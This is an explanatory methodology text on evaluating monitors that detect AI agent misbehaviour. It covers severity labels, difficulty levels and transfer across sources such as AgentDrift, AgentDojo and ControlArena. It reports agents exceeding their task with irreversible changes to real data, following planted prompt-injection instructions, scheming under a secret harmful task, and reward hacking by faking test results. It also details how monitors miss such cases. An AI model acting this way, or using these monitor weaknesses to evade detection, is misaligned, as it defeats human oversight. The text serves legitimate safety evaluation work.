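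Sixteen language models then scored the runs. They were told which type of failure to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where. Apollo Research reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the runs in the same order of severity as the reference labels and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It also reports the average error, which is the average distance between the scores and the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single model, at 0.90. Averaging its scores with GPT-5.5's gave a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85 points.

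The rank correlation between a monitor's scores and severity can still rise after AUROC reaches 1. Suppose ten runs have severities from 1 to 10 and the evaluator treats 6 and above as positive. A monitor gives the five milder runs a score of 2 and the five worse ones a score of 9. Its AUROC is 1, but its rank correlation is 0.87 because it can't order the runs within each group. Even a correlation this high doesn't show that a monitor distinguishes many levels of severity, since this one distinguishes only two. To see where detection fails, an evaluator could set one alarm threshold and report the share of runs flagged at each severity.

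The models' disagreements were most useful on cases that were neither trivial nor catastrophic. In one run, an agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to real data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but scored it 2 because the outcome was harmless, while Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. A company that reviewed only runs scoring 7 or more would have seen this one with GPT-5.5, but not with either Claude model.

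The severity of a failure is different from the difficulty of detecting it. An agent may delete a database in one conspicuous command, or commit a minor violation that takes careful reading to notice. Apollo Research found that nearly every model scored deletions more accurately than other failures, while most models found ignored instructions hardest to score. To build a difficulty curve, an evaluator should therefore vary severity within one type of failure, then check that the milder cases are harder to detect.

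The study's main weakness, as Apollo Research says, is that language models also produced the reference labels. Several models were told which failure had been inserted, and they scored, reviewed and corrected each label. A monitor gets a high score by agreeing with these labels, even where they are wrong. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 labels they checked by hand, but they had adjusted the labelling process until agreement reached that level, so it could be lower on new cases. Only 45 runs have severity 10, the top of the scale, so even a monitor that flagged all of them could have a true miss rate of up to 6.4% at that severity, by the same 95% bound as before.

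### Whether the levels are fair

An evaluator can make any monitor fail by making the test cases hard enough. Xu's hardest level is designed to do this, and nobody should reject a monitor for failing it. Failure matters only at levels where the misbehaviour is real, someone with the same information as the monitor could find it, and the company has reason to expect it.

The evaluator also can't define difficulty by the monitor's mistakes. Suppose two equally good monitors each miss 10% of positives, independently. If she uses the runs that monitor A missed as the hard set, A catches none of them and B catches 90%. B looks far better only because she chose the runs by A's errors.

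Human reviewers can independently check the labels and measure the difficulty of the test cases. One group sees what the simulator inserted and judges whether it is misbehaviour. A second group sees the run without that information and tries to find the problem. If careful reviewers in the second group find 95% of the cases at some difficulty level and the monitor catches 40%, the monitor is missing evidence that was available. If the reviewers also find only 40%, the cases may be too hard for anyone, or may need reviewers with more expertise.

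Checking the labels matters most at the hardest levels, where faint misbehaviour is easy to confuse with none. If 20% of the positives at one level are actually ordinary runs, even an ideal monitor will have an expected AUROC of only 0.90. In Debsarkar and Nahata's data, invalid labels accounted for part of the apparent difficulty of the newer model's backdoors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of misbehaviour monitors, uses yes-or-no labels partly to reduce ambiguity, because no fully verified data exist. A severity scale gives more detail, but reviewers must make finer judgements and will probably disagree more often.

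Language models cannot safely replace these checks. Two leading models approved all 40 types of question in an earlier version of Xu's test. Xu then found, by a simple count, a pattern that both models had missed: the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. The probability of such an uneven split is about 0.00003 if the order is random. A monitor could have used the pattern to spot leaks, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

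Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for artificial failures:

- The failure matches a documented type.
- No baseline that exploits only how the data were made can detect it trivially.
- Altered and unaltered runs are otherwise comparable.
- The labels do not depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the failure is real.

They applied these conditions to two sets of failures they had created. One set did not meet the conditions because a simple rule could find the edits perfectly. They could not determine whether the other set met the first three conditions, and neither set had yet passed human review. They published results on both sets but did not treat the results as evidence.

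Finally, the evaluator should explain how each level relates to the cases she expects in use. A company will find it easier to judge whether a miss would matter if the level is described as "copies 50 customer records instead of 200" rather than "a quarter of the original change". If she can estimate how common each level will be, she can take a weighted mean of the scores, as with easy and hard negatives. Suppose she expects half of real misbehaviour to resemble the half-size change in the first table, 30% the quarter-size change and 20% the eighth-size change. Monitor A's expected AUROC is then 0.93 and monitor B's is 0.82, although they were almost tied on the original test. Those weights are guesses, so she should publish the score at every level so that users can apply their own weights.

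## Testing the monitor on data from another source

The easy and hard versions of the evaluator's test come from the same simulator, so they share its writing style, its tools and its author's idea of misbehaviour. A monitor that depends on any of these could do well on every version and fail elsewhere. To check for this, she needs runs that someone else produced by a different method.

### The procedure

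She first freezes the whole monitor, including the model version, the prompt, any trained weights and the alarm threshold. She then obtains runs from another generator, preferably with tools and tasks that do not appear in her own test, and scores them once. She reports the AUROC on the new runs and the TPR and FPR at the frozen threshold, because a monitor can rank runs as well as before and still raise far too many alarms. If she changes the prompt after seeing the results, she has used the new source for development and needs a third source for the test.

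A low score on the new runs could mean that the monitor doesn't generalize to them, or that no monitor could have separated the two classes there. As a control, she trains or tunes a copy of the monitor on part of the new data and tests it on the rest, keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the split. Suppose the frozen monitor has an AUROC of 0.65 on the new source. If the copy scores 0.95, the new runs contain information that predicts the labels, and the frozen monitor doesn't use it. If the copy also scores about 0.65, the cases may be too hard, the labels may be wrong, or the copy may have had too little data.

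The copy trained on the new source as a control can learn that source's artefacts, so the new source needs floor baselines too.

### Hijacked-agent detectors on two benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven earlier evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agent runs. Six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one. In test sets that included normal examples as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. They found the eleven evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed better ones.

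They then ran the missing tests on their own detectors. The positives are runs in which an agent read planted instructions and acted on them. One benchmark, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic runs that a Llama 3.3 model wrote, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work. The other, AgentDojo, has recorded runs of five commercial models using simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tools. After filtering, AgentDojo had 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 ordinary ones. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

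The table gives the AUROCs. "Behaviour" means ten features that do not name any tool, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' outputs.

| What the detector reads | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
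| numerical embedding of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| words of the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector in the middle column scores at chance, including the two that were nearly perfect on AgentDrift. The clearest case is the text classifier, which caught 76% of hijacked runs on AgentDrift with no false alarms but flagged no runs on AgentDojo at the same threshold. A text classifier trained on AgentDojo scored 0.996 (last column), so the failure isn't because AgentDojo is too hard for a text classifier.

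AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each category of run, and the classifier had learned to recognise the templates' wording. The word with the strongest weight towards "harmless" was "2026", which occurred in 74% of the ordinary training runs, 5% of the hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Deleting that word would not have fixed the data, because the signal was spread over many words of the templates. Removing all digits, or anonymising names, changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

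The word-based control also gets a near-perfect score on AgentDojo, 0.996, but for a different wrong reason. Five fixed strings from the planted instructions occur in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no ordinary run, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The strings also occur in 95% of the runs where the agent read the instructions but did not carry them out. The control's score is therefore mostly evidence that a classifier can detect planted instructions, which is easier than detecting whether the agent obeyed them.

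Abbasi and colleagues could not determine which difference between the benchmarks contributed most to the failure, because the tools, tasks, writers, attacks and labels all differed at once. They did rule out differences in the mix of models. GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, but when they reweighted the hijacked runs to match the mix of models among the ordinary runs, the detector based on behaviour and tool counts still scored only 0.486.

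That detector would have been a poor choice even on data from the same source. Its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.879, but at 2% prevalence, with that benchmark's own mix of ordinary runs and hard negatives, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

### Rankings that reverse when the tools are new

Moving to a new data source can change which monitor performs best, as well as lower the scores. Abbasi and colleagues found that the best monitor can change when they hid the names of a growing share of the tools in the AgentDrift test runs, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown. They changed nothing else about the runs.

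When every tool was known, the detector that reads the order of tools scored highest at 0.936, followed by the one with tool counts at 0.879 and the one with behaviour alone at 0.830. When no tool was known, the ranking reversed, with behaviour alone still at 0.830, tool counts at 0.787 and tool order at 0.674. The reversal happened as the share of tool calls going to known tools fell from 78% to 48%. A company that replaced half of its agents' tools could therefore end up with the wrong detector.

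The reversal occurred because every training run contained tools that the detector recognised, so it never learned to handle runs without them. In such a run, all the tool counts are zero, and the trained weights then multiply the estimated odds of "hijacked" by a constant factor of about five to seven, whether the run is harmless or hijacked. This factor does not change the ranking. The ranking is worse because the remaining weights were fitted together with the tool counts, and on their own they rank runs less well than weights fitted only to behaviour. The constant factor does push more harmless runs over the threshold, and the FPR rose from 19% to 66%. For the detector that reads the order of tools, it rose from 4.5% to 74%.

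Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixes this. With that training, the order-of-tools detector scored 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none known, and its FPR stayed between 5% and 7%. The reversal may also be specific to AgentDrift, where the five domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole groups of tasks in AgentDojo, the detector with tool counts did not consistently do worse than the one without.

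### An untrained monitor that transferred

Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck needs no training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. The model's input includes the names of tools and the arguments the agent gave them, but not the tools' outputs, which contain the planted instructions. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 and measured an AUROC of 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo.

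This monitor scored lower on AgentDrift than the simple detector with tool counts, and far lower than the text classifier. An evaluator who chose a monitor by its AgentDrift score alone would have rejected the only one in the study that worked on both sources. The 0.930 may slightly overstate the monitor's performance, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there.

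AlignmentCheck ranked runs well, but its alarms were not usable. Its own decision rule is to flag a run if it flags any step. On AgentDojo it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of ordinary ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at 2% prevalence. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and only 4% of ordinary ones, for a precision of 0.32 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59). But on AgentDrift the Sonnet version flagged 31% of negatives, and its precision was 0.054. Its false-alarm rate therefore differed eightfold between two synthetic sources, although nobody had trained the monitor, and a company could not use either figure to predict the rate on its own runs.

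AlignmentCheck also depends on tools having informative names. When Abbasi and colleagues masked every name, its AUROC on AgentDrift with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. More generally, an attacker can influence some of the cues that detectors use, so a detector that works on a second source may still fail under attack.

### Tuning on synthetic runs and testing on more realistic ones

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Their monitors are prompted language models that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning and give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The monitors are meant to detect scheming, in which an agent deceives people about its actions while pursuing a goal they did not give it. "Constitutional" refers to the written definition of scheming that language models used to generate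 the synthetic data.

Two generators, STRIDE and Gloom, produced 1,000 runs each, half of them positive. In STRIDE, one model writes an entire transcript and revises it until a second model finds it realistic. In Gloom, one model plays the agent and another invents the output of the agent's tools. The test set was 7,500 runs from ControlArena. In these runs, agents based on three commercial models worked in real software environments, including a version of AgentDojo. In the positive runs, the agent had a secret harmful task as well as its ordinary one, and a program checked that it had completed the harmful task.

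Tuning began with a choice among 15 prompts and three models, measured by partial AUROC up to an FPR of 20%, for which chance is 0.1. The combination that did best on Gloom scored 0.853 on ControlArena, and the one that did best on STRIDE scored 0.866. (An appendix gives 0.863 and 0.889 for the selected prompts.) Prompts that did better on STRIDE also did better on ControlArena. The best prompt on Gloom did slightly worse on ControlArena than the middling one, but the difference was within the margin of error. A monitor can therefore learn something about scheming from invented transcripts that still applies when the agent's actions have real effects.

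Further tuning of prompts that were already good mostly failed to help. Storf and colleagues rewrote the best prompts by hand after studying the errors, and also with automatic optimisers. Scores on ControlArena usually stayed the same or fell. The one clear exception was rewriting by hand on STRIDE. An instruction that fixed one kind of error tended to cause errors of another kind, because a sentence such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" affects the model's judgement of every run. The prompts also began to fit peculiarities of the synthetic data. Rewriting by hand did lead to real gains on the test set when it started from a one-line prompt.

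A control monitor tuned on 1,000 separate ControlArena runs scored 0.81 on the test set (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than those tuned on synthetic data. The remaining errors are therefore unlikely to come only from the change of source. But the control had one round of rewriting and covered only some of the environments, so a better control might have scored higher.

Scores differed widely between environments, which the average doesn't show. In a smaller experiment with an open model, Kimi K2.6, the best of the 15 prompts had a partial AUROC of 0.99 on command-line tasks and on AgentDojo, 0.78 on SHADE-Arena's office tasks, and 0.75 on tasks where the agent could edit the code that runs it. Two of the five environments were near the ceiling, so the researchers would have learned very little from a second source made only of those two.

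One likely reason for the difference from AgentDrift is how much each monitor could learn from its synthetic data. Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier could weight up to 50,000 words and word pairs, while choosing among 45 combinations of prompt and model leaves little room for memorising templates. The studies also differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Training on synthetic data doesn't always stop a monitor from working on data from another source. When Storf and colleagues gently fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on their 2,000 synthetic runs, it did about as well on ControlArena as it did with the best prompt.

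*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* (2025), which studied the same kind of monitor, reported a fall in AUROC from 99.3% in training to 93.9% on its test set. Near the ceiling, a fall of 5.4 percentage points is a large loss. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, the distance between the class means would have dropped from 3.5 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the share of positives caught at an FPR of 1% from about 87% to 44%.

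The fall has more than one possible cause. The training runs contained sabotage, while the test runs contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass its tests. The researchers had also chosen the monitor for its training score, which makes that score somewhat too high. And they had used language models to find wrong labels, but those models probably miss the same things as the monitors. The models would then find easy labelling mistakes but leave difficult ones, which inflates the scores of any similar monitor. The researchers suggest labelling a random sample by hand to estimate the size of this effect.

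### More runs or more kinds of runs

If a monitor fails on a new source because its training data were too narrow, the evaluator has to decide whether to generate more runs or more varied ones. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examines this choice for activation probes. Each probe checked conversations for a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm someone, or a reply that followed the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the tests used 14 separate datasets.

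When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the tests, going from 80 to 590 training conversations raised mean AUROC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes probes, at most 0.06 for harm probes, and between 0.08 and 0.21 for instruction probes. The three concepts were about equally easy to learn within one kind of conversation, where 7 to 17 examples were typically enough for half of the possible improvement. They differed in how well a probe trained on a single kind of synthetic conversation worked on the other kinds, where the median AUROC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions.

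Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule. With K kinds of conversation, and an AUROC of T when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, a mixed training set must be larger than a set of one kind by a factor of about

1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − T)

With six kinds and T = 0.80, the factor is 3. It is 1 if every kind covers the others perfectly, and K, the number of kinds, if no kind covers any other at all. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 datasets of real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 synthetic datasets.

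An evaluator of agent monitors can compute T from her own simulated runs, for example by training a probe on data theft and testing it on sabotage. The result will probably be optimistic, since median T was lower on real conversations (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59) than on synthetic ones, perhaps because synthetic conversations by the same writer resemble each other more than real ones do.

The study's control probes, trained on data from the test sources themselves, scored about 0.98 for all three concepts. Instruction probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations, generated from a general prompt with no information about the test sources, scored only 0.67 to 0.79. The low scores therefore came from the synthetic data, not from the probe or the task.

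### Finding the cause of a drop

A monitor can perform worse on a new source because it learned artefacts of the original data, because its threshold no longer fits, or because the new source has harder cases or different labels. The table lists the results that suggest each cause.

| Result on the new source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AUROC holds, but the TPR or FPR at the frozen threshold changes | The scores have shifted and the threshold no longer fits. |
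| AUROC falls, and a control trained on the new source does well | The monitor learned something specific to the old source, or the labels mean something different. |
| AUROC falls, and the control does badly too | The cases are harder, or many labels are wrong. |
| AUROC recovers when the same people relabel both sources by one definition | The labels differed. |

A shifted threshold is the easiest problem to recognise and repair. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the step-embedding detector on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested it on banking, its AUROC was still 0.917, but the threshold that caught 80% of training positives caught only 35% of those in banking. In the web domain, setting the threshold by the same rule gave a false-alarm rate of 10.6%, compared with 0.1% when the detector had trained on every domain. An evaluator can fix this by setting a new threshold on ordinary runs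 from the new source and testing it on other runs, but a new threshold won't help if the detector no longer ranks positives above negatives.

Changing the agent's model can make a monitor worse at separating failed runs from healthy ones, as well as shifting the threshold it needs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict the next step of healthy runs and raises its score when the prediction is wrong. It is meant to detect failures such as loops and corrupted data, not deliberate misbehaviour. When the monitor was fitted to an agent based on Qwen 2.5 and applied to one based on Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC was 0.885. A new threshold cannot change AUROC, so the monitor must have needed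 a new model of normal behaviour. It had failed because the Llama agent's ordinary behaviour differed from the Qwen agent's, not because of artefacts in the data.

In a second case from Dubey, moving from the larger Qwen model to a smaller one again brought the monitor down to about chance. Recalibrating the monitor, which served as the control, raised its score only to 0.556. The smaller agent's failures may be hard for any monitor of this type to detect, so the fall to chance is not clear evidence that the monitor fails to transfer.

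Harder cases can also lower the detection rate much more than the AUROC. On a public set of 1,882 runs from other researchers' agents, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures when false alarms were limited to 5%, which is no better than flagging runs at random. Dubey attributes the low detection rate to how little time the monitor had, though an evaluator who saw only the AUROC and the detection rate would suspect the threshold. In 61% of the failed runs, no more than three steps followed the first mistake, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 51% of the failed runs in which at least nine steps followed, but these made up only 7% of failures.

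The choice of which runs count as negatives can change the result even if the monitor stays the same. AgentDojo includes 4,987 runs in which the agent encountered planted instructions but the attack failed. Abbasi and colleagues left these runs out of their main test. When they added them as negatives, the AUROC of the transferred detector with tool counts rose from 0.473 to 0.626, because the detector scored failed attacks lower than ordinary runs. Anyone comparing two sources should therefore check how each one labels failed attacks, and report the score with and without them.

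The evaluator can separate learned artefacts from the other causes by changing one thing at a time, which Abbasi and colleagues also recommend for future benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her monitor scores 1.00 on her own runs and 0.70 on the new source. She has a different model write both classes of runs for her original tasks and tools, and the monitor scores 0.73. She then has the original model write runs with the new tools, and the monitor scores 0.98. The monitor probably relied on the original model's style, and the new tools hardly matter. A change in the labels could produce the same pattern, so she should use the same definition of misbehaviour throughout and have people check a sample of the labels.

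### Why a second synthetic source is not deployment

Two simulators can share the faults that matter most. In AgentDrift the hijacked runs come from a script, and in ControlArena the agent misbehaves because someone told it to. An agent that misbehaves on its own may take different actions at different times. ControlArena's positives also include only runs in which the agent completed its harmful task, although a company would want to know about failed attempts too. Storf and colleagues excluded about 49% of the runs with a harmful task because no check could confirm success, and they could not distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt.

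*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes a more realistic kind of misbehaviour, in which some agents with no instruction to cheat invented successful test results or wrote code that worked only for the tests. When human review suggested that a run in the test set had the wrong label, the paper excluded the run instead of relabelling it, and it says this may have biased its monitors against unprompted misbehaviour. An evaluator who finds runs with unprompted misbehaviour could keep them as a small separate set of positives.

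The number of sources limits what she can conclude, just as the number of templates does. If the monitor does well on two new sources, the 95% upper bound on the share of sources where it would fail is 78%, even if those two were a random sample of all the sources it might be used on.

She can estimate an upper limit on the FPR from real runs without labelling them. Almost every real run is harmless, so the FPR is at most about the share of runs that raise an alarm. If the frozen threshold flags 0.5% of 20,000 real runs, the FPR on those runs is at most about 0.5%. She should not combine those real negatives with simulated positives to compute an AUROC, since a classifier could then score 1 by telling real runs from simulated ones. Two of the eleven evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit used harmless and harmful runs from different sources.
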